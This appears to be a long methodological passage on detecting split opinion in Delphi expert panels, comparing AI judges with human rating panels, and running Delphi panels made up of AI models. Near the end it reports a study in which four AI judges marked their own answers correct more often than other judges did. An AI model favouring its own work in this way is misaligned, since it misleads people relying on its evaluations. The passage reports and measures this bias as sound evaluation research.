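Skewness measures how lopsided the ratings are. Kurtosis is high when a few ratings lie far from the rest and reaches its minimum of 1 when the ratings divide equally between two points, which gives a bimodality coefficient (BC) of 1. BC values above 5/9 (about 0.556), the value for a uniform distribution, suggest two peaks. According to *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013), the coefficient first appeared in a 1990 SAS manual under the heading "Miscellaneous Formulas".

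The formula correctly ranks B (0.93) above D (0.65), but both exceed the benchmark, as would a panel spread evenly over a 5-point scale (0.59). C scores highest, at 0.96, because of its skewness of −1.7. The formula can therefore make a panel with many high ratings and a few low ones appear more split than a panel with two camps of equal size.

Pfister and colleagues show the same problem with 100 invented values on a scale from 1 to 11. A lopsided distribution with one peak scored above the benchmark and higher than a similar distribution with two peaks. This matters for Delphi panels because their ratings often crowd towards the upper end of the scale.

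The original SAS formula corrects for the size of the sample:

BC = (m₃² + 1) / (m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here m₃ is the skewness and m₄ the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), both corrected for small samples. D then scores 0.41, below the benchmark, and B scores 0.58, just above it. In a panel of eight, even a perfectly equal split scores only 0.48. Pfister and colleagues warn that several formulas are in use, so a report has to name the one it used. They also note that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, so there is no proper significance test for it.

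### The dip test

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) provides a significance test for whether ratings have more than one peak. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of ratings at or below each point. If the ratings have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the panel's curve and the closest curve of that form. The researcher compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, and a dip larger than 95% of these is evidence of more than one peak.

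The dip test suits continuous data but can fail badly with whole-number ratings. In statement A, five of the twelve experts chose 7 and five chose 8, so the panel's cumulative curve has two steps of 5/12. The cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so it must differ from the panel's curve at one of these steps by at least half the step's height, or 0.21. The largest possible dip is 0.25, and the 5% cut-off for twelve ratings is about 0.13, so the test rejects a single peak even though ten of the experts chose adjacent ratings.

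The dip test would therefore find several peaks in A, the statement with the most agreement, and A's dip is even larger than B's (0.20). C and D would both pass as one-peaked. Researchers can break the ties by adding a small random number to each rating, but then the result depends on the random numbers. A better method would be to compare the panel with random samples of whole-number ratings from a one-peaked distribution.

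The dip test's cut-off also depends on the sample size. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) addresses this by subtracting the average dip of uniform samples of the same size from the observed dip, then dividing by the standard deviation of those samples' dips. One cut-off then works for all sample sizes. On more than 88,000 real distributions of opinion, this score and the ordinary test almost always agreed. The score is easier to compare between panels, but it has the same problem with tied ratings.

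### How well the statistics find two camps

In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) used 17,600 simulated samples to compare the bimodality coefficient, the dip test, and a third method that checks whether two bell curves fit the data better than one. In most samples, they created a second group by moving 5% to 50% of the values one to eight standard deviations away from the rest. The table below gives both figures where their text and summary table differ slightly.

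| Method | Found two groups when there were two | Found two groups when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodality coefficient | 64% or 65% | 14% or 21% |
| Dip test | 58% or 65% | 0% |
| Two bell curves against one | 94% or 95% | 81% |

Freeman and Dale preferred the dip test because it gave no false positives. Its misses are less serious than they look, because some of the samples counted as having two groups had only one peak. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation merge into a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart.

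The smaller a camp is, the further it has to be from the other values before the dip test can detect it. In samples of 2,000 without skew, a camp with half the values had to be about three standard deviations from the rest, and a camp with a tenth of them about five. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* similarly reports that, with two groups of 15,500 values each, the test became reliable only when the centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

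Delphi panels are much smaller than any of these samples. Freeman and Dale simulated no samples smaller than 250 values and warned that the bimodality coefficient may be unstable with ten or fewer. A small panel may also include too few members of a camp for any statistic to detect it. If 30% of the experts in a field oppose a treatment, about a quarter of randomly chosen panels of twelve will include at most two opponents.

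A bootstrap can't show the uncertainty in an agreement coefficient when a small panel is unanimous, because every resample is unanimous too. Ruedin's software can instead randomly move some ratings to a neighbouring point and recalculate the coefficient. This shows how much the result depends on small errors in the ratings, but not what another panel would have answered.

These comparisons come from psychology and opinion research. The simulation of Delphi surveys by Birko and colleagues did not include these statistics, so its results don't indicate which works best for panels of 10 to 20. For such panels the histogram is the safest choice, and Pfister and colleagues recommend checking it when the bimodality coefficient and the dip test disagree.

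### Comparing groups of panellists

A researcher who suspects that a split follows profession or nationality can compare two groups with the Mann-Whitney U test. The test puts both groups' ratings in one ordered list and checks whether one group's ratings tend to be higher. It uses only the order of the ratings.

Comparing groups of experts can work in a small panel when the groups differ sharply. Suppose the six experts who rated statement B 2 or 3 were all surgeons and the other six were all physicians. If profession had nothing to do with the ratings, a split this clean would occur by chance in only one panel in 462. With three experts in each group, it would occur in one panel in ten.

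Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 experts in each group. For their study of European football, they wanted at least 20 from each of four groups, and they point out that a panel of 80 would require 800 invitations at a response rate of 10%. They inspected the histograms of all 15 statements and found little sign of opposing camps. They then compared each pair of groups on every statement, making 90 comparisons, of which four or five would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

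Another suggestion is to look for groups in the rating patterns themselves, such as optimists and pessimists about technology. This could reveal a split that no recorded characteristic of the panelists explains. A researcher can't then use the same ratings to test whether the groups differ, because the groups were formed from those differences.

### Has the whole distribution settled?

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer's stability test, which treats a change below 15% as stable, compares entire histograms from two rounds:

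share changed = ½ × Σ |count in this round − count in the last round| / n

Halving is necessary because each person who changes a rating lowers one count and raises another.

Suppose a panel's ratings changed from those of statement B to those of statement D between two rounds. The median, quartiles and mean would all stay the same, so a researcher who tracked only those numbers would miss the change. At least seven of the twelve experts (58%) must have changed their ratings, because the differences between the two rows of counts add up to 14.

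Conversely, a single changed rating, only 8% of the total, can move the median of statement B from 5 to 7.5.

Holey and colleagues published the full distribution of answers to one statement, so the same calculation can be done for a real panel. Between the first two rounds, the share who agreed rose by 18 percentage points, while the shares who strongly agreed, had no opinion or disagreed fell by 2, 8 and 8 points. These differences add up to 36, and half of that gives a share changed of about 18%. Between the last two rounds, 10 points moved from "agree" to "strongly agree", a change of 10%. By the 15% rule, the panel therefore settled only in the third round. Panellists who skipped the second round may account for some of the first change.

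The 15% limit is strict for small panels. In a panel of twelve it allows only one change, and in a panel of six it allows none. The test also counts a move from 7 to 8 the same as a move from 2 to 8, and it can't detect when two panellists swap positions.

*The Delphi Technique (1986)* reports a six-round experiment in which groups reached stability after the fourth round. The classic Delphi has four rounds, but most health studies have only two or three.

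### Positions and conditions instead of a single verdict

When a split is real and lasting, the researcher can report it as the result. Hsu and Sandford's *The Delphi Technique* describes the policy Delphi, which aims to produce the strongest possible opposing views on an issue for policymakers to consider. PH Gmünd's *Delphi variants* describes it as a way of mapping dissent and distinguishes it from the argumentative Delphi, which concentrates on the experts' reasons for their ratings. Murray Turoff wrote a chapter on the policy Delphi in Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook, which also contains Jillson's policy Delphi on drug abuse.

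For statement B, a policy Delphi would report the arguments for each position and how many experts held it. Policymakers would still have to decide between the positions, and searching for the strongest opposing views can make a fringe opinion look as important as the majority's. Reporting the number of supporters reduces that risk, but those numbers show the balance of opinion in the field only if the panel is representative.

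A graded scheme keeps the idea of consensus but divides it into types. Speed and Metwally use four classes for ratings on a 5-point scale:

| Class | Ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% on the same side (4–5 or 1–2) | Clearly shared and generally applicable |
| Conditional | Varied | The same conditions or limits explain the differences |
| Operational | 67% to 74% on the same side | The rest have only minor reservations |
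| Divergent | No coherent agreement | Impossible to reconcile |

The percentages are coarse for the panels of six experts that rated the training statements, since four of six is 67% and five of six is 83%. A statement can therefore meet the numerical threshold for strong consensus with one expert opposed, and operational consensus always means four against two. The classes also do not capture the experts' reasons, which could be entirely different even when 80% of a panel agrees.

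Unlike a scheme that grades only ratings, this one also considers the reasons behind them. The facilitator sorted the reasons into seven types, including research evidence, practical experience and feasibility. The types can help a reader judge a dissent, since an objection that cites a clinical trial needs a different response from one about cost.

### What to report for each statement

A report can give most of this information in a few lines. For statement C, it would contain the following:

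| What to report | Statement C |
|---|---|
| Number of experts who rated it | 12 |
| Count of each rating | Two 1s, eight 8s, two 9s |
| Median and quartiles, with the formula | 8; quartiles 8 and 8 (inclusive) |
| Share at each end of the scale | 83% rated it 7 to 9, 17% rated it 1 to 3 |
| Verdict and the rule set in advance | Consensus if the median is at least 7 and the IQR at most 2 |
| Change since the previous round | First-round counts and the share changed |
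| Ratings by group | Professions or roles of the ten supporters and two opponents |
| Reasons | Arguments from both sides, including any conditions |

The first five rows take little space and need no new statistics. A small panel may need a less detailed group breakdown, because naming the professions of two opponents could reveal who they are.

The last row matters most for C. Although the statement passed, the two opponents' reasons determine whether the researcher should reword it, split it by type of patient, or print a warning of serious harm next to the recommendation.

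## One AI model as judge, measured against the panel

Some studies need far more ratings than any panel of experts can supply. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI models' diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital and needed more than 10,000 ratings of their quality. Panels of specialists supplied 330, and AI judges, which are language models that rate items in place of people, supplied the rest. Whether a judge seems good enough to replace a panel depends partly on how researchers compare the two, and they usually use the panel's median or mean.

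### From an item to a score

The researcher gives the model an item, a scale, and instructions that explain the criteria. The model returns a score, with reasons if the researcher asks for them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) gave two judges a question and an answer and asked for a score from 0 to 100, based on criteria that included correctness and clarity. Tiwari also described five bands of scores for the judges.

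In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated the judge's score without having it write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next, so Narayanan averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability. If the model puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the score is 4.4.

A model can give an item the same score every time and still disagree with a human panel. Tiwari had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 answers three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. Nine people who scored the same answers agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Their average scores correlated at only 0.28 with LLaMA's scores and 0.34 with Qwen's.

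Larger models usually come closer to human ratings. But asking any single model three times is like sending one panellist the same questionnaire three times, so an IQR of 0 across the answers does not show that experts agree.

### The panel's median as the answer key

To validate a judge, a researcher usually takes items that several people have rated and reduces each item's ratings to one number, the median or the mean. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call this number the pooled label. The researcher then measures how well the judge's scores match the pooled labels. A correlation shows whether the judge and the panel put the items in a similar order. Krippendorff's alpha also falls when the judge scores everything too high or too low. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

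This procedure treats the pooled label as the right answer, so the scoring ignores any information the median leaves out. On statement B, where the hypothetical experts split into two camps, the median is 5. A judge that answers 5 gets a perfect score though no expert gave that rating, while a judge that answers 8 is three points off though five experts gave that rating. On statement C, a judge that agrees with the two experts who answered 1 is marked wrong.

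He and colleagues call this way of treating the pooled label the "ground-truth illusion". It matters most when a researcher tries several models and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels, because that selects the model that best reproduces the panel's summary.

### Why a judge can seem better than an expert

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers to rate ten pieces of AI-written business advice on four criteria from 1 to 5, which makes 40 ratings per manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated the same advice. Its scores correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The researchers took this as evidence that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another.

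The two figures are not comparable. The judge's figure measures agreement with the average of 16 managers, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, while the managers' figure measures agreement between one manager and another. A fair comparison would measure how well one manager matches the average of the other 15.

That can be estimated from the published figures. Put every manager's ratings on a common scale with a variance of 1, and suppose that any two managers correlate at r. The covariance between one manager and the average of k others is then r. The variance of that average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is less than 1 because the quirks cancel. Dividing r by the square root of this variance gives

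correlation with the average of k others = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, the result is 0.34. By the same calculation in reverse, a judge that correlates at 0.715 with the average of 16 managers would correlate at about 0.33 with a single manager.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One manager with one other manager (published) | 0.158 |
| Judge with one manager (calculated) | 0.33 |
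| One manager with the average of the other 15 (calculated) | 0.34 |
| Judge with the average of all 16 (published) | 0.715 |

On either fair comparison, the judge is about twice as close to the managers as they are to one another, while the published figures suggest it is more than four times as close. The calculation is approximate because it assumes all pairs correlate equally, but some pairs had correlations as high as 0.88.

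The remaining gap may be real, because a judge that applies one standard throughout has fewer quirks than a person. But the managers' ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation to correlate, and the order of the items depended on small differences near the top of the scale.

The judge was also about a point stricter, with an average of 3.53, and its score was within one point of the managers' average for only 57.5% of the 40 ratings. That difference doesn't lower the correlation, but it can change the result of a consensus rule with a cut-off. The managers gave the advice an average of 4.66 for respecting the stated constraints, while the judge's average was 3.20. With a cut-off of 4, the advice would pass on the managers' average and fail on the judge's, even though the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90.

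### Held-out raters in software engineering

He and colleagues applied the fair comparison to three collections of human ratings that earlier researchers had used to validate AI judges for software engineering. In each, several people had rated short pieces of text or code:

| | Code summaries | Commit messages | Code readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Descriptions of what some code does | Programmers' notes on their changes | Short pieces of code |
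| Items | 1,163 | 400 | 124 |
| Ratings per item | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Best judge in the original study | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 | Mistral Large |

They first sorted the items by how closely people agreed. A code summary had high consensus if all three ratings were the same, partial if two were, and low if all three differed. For commit messages, the ratings had to be identical for high consensus and no more than one point apart for partial consensus. On every criterion, more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus. Half of the commit messages had low consensus on how well they explained the reason for a change.

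Next, He and colleagues compared each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings. This agreement is the baseline for the judge, which they compared with the median of the whole panel. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for five of their nine comparisons, along with their own results for three newer models.

| Criterion | Raters with one another | Held-out rater | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
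|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries: adequate content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Code summaries: conciseness (Java) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

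The original judge did worse than the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, though the difference for readability was not statistically significant. It appears to beat people on readability and on the reasons for a change if it is compared with the first column instead. The newer models did no better overall, and each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons.

He and colleagues gave the newer models prompts that the original researchers had written for older ones, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. The panel is also an imperfect benchmark. On readability, Mistral Large was 0.27 behind the held-out rater for high-consensus items, but the gap fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant when the researchers used only the other eight raters to choose the items and set the label.

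### How choosing disputed items flatters a judge

Earlier researchers had noticed that AI judges seem to do best on the items that people dispute most, and He et al. found the same pattern. Where raters disagreed about how well a commit message explained a change, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the raters reached 0.40 with one another. Much of this lead came from comparing GPT-4 with the pooled label but the raters with one another, since a held-out rater reached 0.57. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

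On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still agreed with the panel more closely than a held-out rater did. Its alpha for adequate content was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out rater's was close to 0. The way researchers pick disputed items can produce this gap, so it may be weaker evidence for the judge than it appears.

Suppose three equally good raters each score items at their true quality plus a random error. A researcher picks out the items on which two of them differ by two points, such as 2 and 4. The third rater's errors played no part in the choice, so this person's ratings will tend to fall between the other two, near their median of 3. The third rater will therefore seem to have better judgement than the other two, even though all three are equally good.

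He et al. tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, used the disagreement between the other two to pick the disputed summaries, and measured the held-out rater's lead over them. The lead was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. So an ordinary rater gains at least as much from this selection as the AI judge does.

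Each commit message had six ratings, so three raters could decide which messages were disputed while the other three provided the comparison. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the six, GPT-4's lead on the reasons for a change shrank to 0.03. It kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when it was compared with individual raters and no median was used.

They recommend that researchers publish every individual rating, report results separately for each level of consensus, and leave disputed items to people.

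### A single score that leaves out split items

He and colleagues also propose a single score for ranking judges, which they call Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It is 0 for a scorer that draws ratings at random, in the proportions people used overall, and 1 for a typical human rater. Three average distances go into it for each item: C between pairs of people, D between the judge and the people, and R between the random scorer and the people. Each item has a weight w, which is R − C, or 0 if that is negative:

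HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

Their example uses three people and a scale from 1 to 5, with all ratings equally common overall. The judge rates the first two items 4:

| People's ratings | C | R | Weight | Judge's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | any |

The HCA is 2.67 ÷ 4.44 = 0.60, so the judge closes 60% of the distance between random scoring and a typical person.

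The third item has a weight of 0 because the people differ from one another more than they differ from random ratings. The same would happen to statement B if all nine ratings were equally common in its study, because the experts are 3.20 points apart on average and a random scorer is 3.08 points from them. Between 4% and 34% of the items in the three collections had a weight of 0. The score therefore doesn't penalise a judge for missing a median that means little, but it also doesn't measure how well the judge handles split opinion.

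By this measure too, most judges did worse than people. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the three newest models scored below 0, meaning their ratings were further from people's ratings than random ratings were. Some readability scores exceeded 1, but He and colleagues warn against reading those as superhuman, because people agreed so little on readability that random ratings were hard to tell apart from human ones.

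### Studies in which the judge does well

The hospital study had more favourable results. For each of 300 patients, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then rated one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the same diagnoses against the panel's, and Bassett and colleagues averaged the three models' scores. A second human panel re-rated 30 of the diagnoses. The table shows how closely the AI ratings and the second panel's ratings matched those of the original panels, by rank correlation and by weighted kappa, which also accounts for differences in level.

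| Criterion | AI judges: correlation | Second panel: correlation | AI judges: kappa | Second panel: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The AI judges were ahead in every comparison, but the size of their lead is uncertain. With only 30 cases, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.66. Averaging the ratings of three judges also removes some of their individual quirks, as it does for managers. The leads in kappa are much smaller, partly because the judges were about a point stricter than the panels.

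Bassett and colleagues corrected for the strictness by fitting a curve that maps each judge's scores to the panels' scores. This raised the scores but bunched them together at the top of the scale, and the gap between the best and worst diagnosing models fell from 29% to 13%.

The panels may sometimes have been wrong. Senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the AI models' diagnoses differed most from the panel's, and Bassett and colleagues report that the results favoured the models. If the panel was wrong in those cases, a judge that agreed with it made the same mistake. Because the cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they can't show how often panels are wrong.

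*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with four graduate students. The students and the model read the same 40 statements from online political discussions and marked whether each speaker opposed a proposal, supported it or was neutral. For each of the 160 combinations of statement and student, the researchers held out that student's rating and checked whether it or the model's rating was closer to the average of the other three students. The model was closer in 36 cases and the student in 10, with 114 ties.

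Goyal and colleagues report that the model matched or beat the student in 94% of cases, but the student also matched or beat the model in 78%. The 160 cases overlap because each of the 40 statements appears four times. Counted by statement, the model did better on 21, the students did better on 4, and they tied on 15, which is still a clear advantage for the model.

In a larger test, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI-written answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. Nine AI judges marked the same answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, slightly below the 0.709 that a held-out physician reached with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa between two physicians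 was lower, at 0.612, but it isn't comparable with the judge's score because it measures agreement with one physician rather than with a majority. The other eight judges ranged from 0.33 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The agreement figures did not show two other problems. Five of the judges had written some of the answers, and four of those five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. In the hospital study, by contrast, no judge favoured its own diagnoses. The judges also rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on 3% of the easiest questions and 14% of the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. A Delphi panellist who can't judge an item can usually say so, but when an AI judge always gives a rating, readers can't tell which items it was unable to judge.

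In these three studies, the hospital judges could check against a reference diagnosis, the medical judges against a reference answer, and GPT-4o against the speaker's own words. The judges in He and colleagues' study often had to rate qualities such as conciseness, which have no such reference. This may explain part of the difference, and it matters for Delphi panels because they often rate importance or desirability, which also lack a reference.

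### A minority reading that no model reproduced

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI models graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All had the question, the official grading rules and the model answer. The examiners disagreed, and the researchers could trace the reason.

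On ten of the answers, the examiners agreed about as closely as the three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups. The other five answers were to a question about when a company director's dealings with outsiders bind the company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not cover this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on these five answers was −0.34.

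Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted the models by their average score on three of these answers:

| Average score | Reading | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | In or near the two lenient examiners' range | 22 |
| 3 to 5 | Between the two readings | 3 |
| Below 3 | Near the strict examiner's range | 1 |

The model in the last row, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 but did not consistently score from 1 to 2. No model reproduced the strict reading, and the lenient group included models of every size, price and developer in the study.

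Over all 15 answers, the three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. The models agree more closely because they nearly all take the same side on a question that the rules leave open, so their higher alpha doesn't show that they are better graders.

The pooled label makes this hard to notice. If the examiners score an answer 1, 7 and 7, the median is 7, which hides the strict examiner's score. A judge that gives 7 matches the label exactly, while one that agrees with the strict examiner is six points off. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with the panel will filter out any model that takes the minority view.

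The strict reading comes from one examiner, and the study can't show how common it is among Thai examiners. If a third of them shared it, a random sample of 26 would almost certainly include some who did. If only one in twenty did, about a quarter of such samples would include none. The researchers consider it a legitimate interpretation of the rules. If it is, a student's result depends on the choice of interpretation, which the models' high agreement conceals.

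### Agreement depends on which people the researcher asks

Narayanan's study shows the effect of changing the panel while keeping the judge and items the same. It uses 1,600 news article summaries written by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had each rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.03 to 0.07. Narayanan also tried five smaller versions. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or lower.

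The crowdworkers agreed with one another to some extent, since one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's average no better than the judge's ratings did. The two panels seem to have responded to different things. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's. The crowd's ratings varied more with the article.

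A researcher who had only the crowd's ratings would have found a reliable panel and concluded that the judge was useless. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, but the study shows that the crowd and expert panels are not interchangeable. A correlation "with humans" therefore means little unless the researcher says who the humans were.

The panels also differed in that the crowdworkers rated once, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, much like a Delphi panel. According to the original study of these summaries, the experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second.

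Feedback like this makes the held-out comparison unfair to a judge that has not seen the other experts' ratings. A held-out expert who has seen them is no longer independent of them and will match their median more closely than a newcomer would. For a Delphi panel, comparing the judge with the first-round ratings would be fairer.

### A model beside a Delphi panel

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used a Delphi panel to find where experts agree before comparing them with a model. In Germany, 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI systems used in teaching, from 1 (not at all important) to 9 (absolutely important). Twenty-nine principles reached consensus, which required an IQR of at most 1 and a rating of 8 or 9 from at least 70% of the experts.

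Autenrieth took the rule from von der Gracht, whose limit of 1 was meant for shorter scales, so some of the 19 principles that failed might have passed under Shawahna's limit of 2. Three of the four principles on emotion and aesthetics would still have failed, with medians of 7 and IQRs of 2.5 to 4. Autenrieth traced this spread to a split among the experts. About 45% thought AI could improve the emotional side of learning, and about 55% had fundamental objections, such as the risk of manipulation.

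GPT-5.1 compared scenarios instead of rating the principles. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle, one following it, one neutral and one contradicting it. The model chose one scenario from every possible pair of the 144, ten times per pair, making 102,960 choices in total. It clearly preferred scenarios that followed principles the experts agreed on, such as letting learners discover patterns for themselves.

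GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotion in 60% of their comparisons, a higher rate than for any other topic, although the experts were split on emotional support. Of the 17 experts in the last round, only 6% wanted AI to provide this support directly. Another 47% wanted AI to recognise stress and refer the learner to a person, and 47% thought either approach could be right, depending on the situation.

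Autenrieth concludes that the model departs from the experts exactly where they disagree with one another, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The 60% includes scenarios that contradict a principle, so a topic scores well if its worst scenarios are less objectionable than those on other topics, such as one that presents Western culture as superior. The topics on which experts agreed most also scored nearly as high, with 56% for scenarios about how people learn. And a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate that both depend on the situation, as nearly half of the experts did.

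Giving a judge more options would not solve the problem as long as it returns one number and the researcher compares that number with a median. He and colleagues suggest developing judges that predict the whole distribution of human ratings. For statement B, such a judge would have to predict that about half of the ratings fall at the bottom of the scale and half at the top. The researcher could then compare the predicted histogram with the panel's, using the calculation that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer used to compare two Delphi rounds.

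## Panels made up of AI models

A researcher can also run a Delphi panel made up of several AI models, or of one model in several roles. Like a human panel, it produces a median, a range and written reasons. The range may not mean the same thing as in a human panel, because its meaning depends on why the models' answers differ.

### From a human protocol to an automated one

Some researchers already use Delphi panels of people to estimate the risks of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the same background material and gives a first estimate with written reasons. The researchers calculate the median, lead a discussion focused on the points of disagreement, and collect second estimates. The experts do not have to reach consensus or change their answers.

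Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the people in this kind of procedure with AI models:

1. The researcher writes down the question, the evidence and the assumptions.
2. The researcher gives each panellist a role. For questions about cyberattacks there were five: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
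3. Each panellist answers separately, with an estimate, a plausible range where the study needs one, and reasons.
4. Another model acts as mediator. It receives the answers without names and summarises their spread and the main arguments for higher and lower values, but recommends none.
5. Each panellist reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
6. The program combines the final answers, using the mean for most quantities and the median when a few answers are much larger than the rest.

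All five panellists run on the same model. Human panellists differ because they have had different careers, but here the variety has to come from a few lines of text describing each role.

### Estimates that can be checked

Nobody knows the true probability that a particular cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on quantities with published answers. They used three benchmarks that measure how many security tasks AI agents can complete. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading commercial models of 2025, with errors in percentage points.

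| Test | Correlation with true rate (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two freely downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, was clearly worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74.

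Memory of the published figures alone does not explain the models' accuracy. When the researchers asked for the Cybench rates without showing any other results, the average errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. The panels also depended on being told which agents they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of agents and tests, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing produces a negative correlation here because the average of the remaining agents is slightly lower whenever the hidden rate is high.

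The BountyBench correlation somewhat overstates the panels' skill, because the test has three types of task that differ greatly in difficulty. Agents repaired 25% to 90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5%. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a single type the panels' correlation was 0.71. More importantly for the Delphi method, the panellists in all these tests answered only once. The high correlations therefore show that the models can estimate such figures from good evidence, but not that mediation and revision improve the estimates.

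The panellists were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test, which is too few for 90% intervals. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

### Comparison with three human panels

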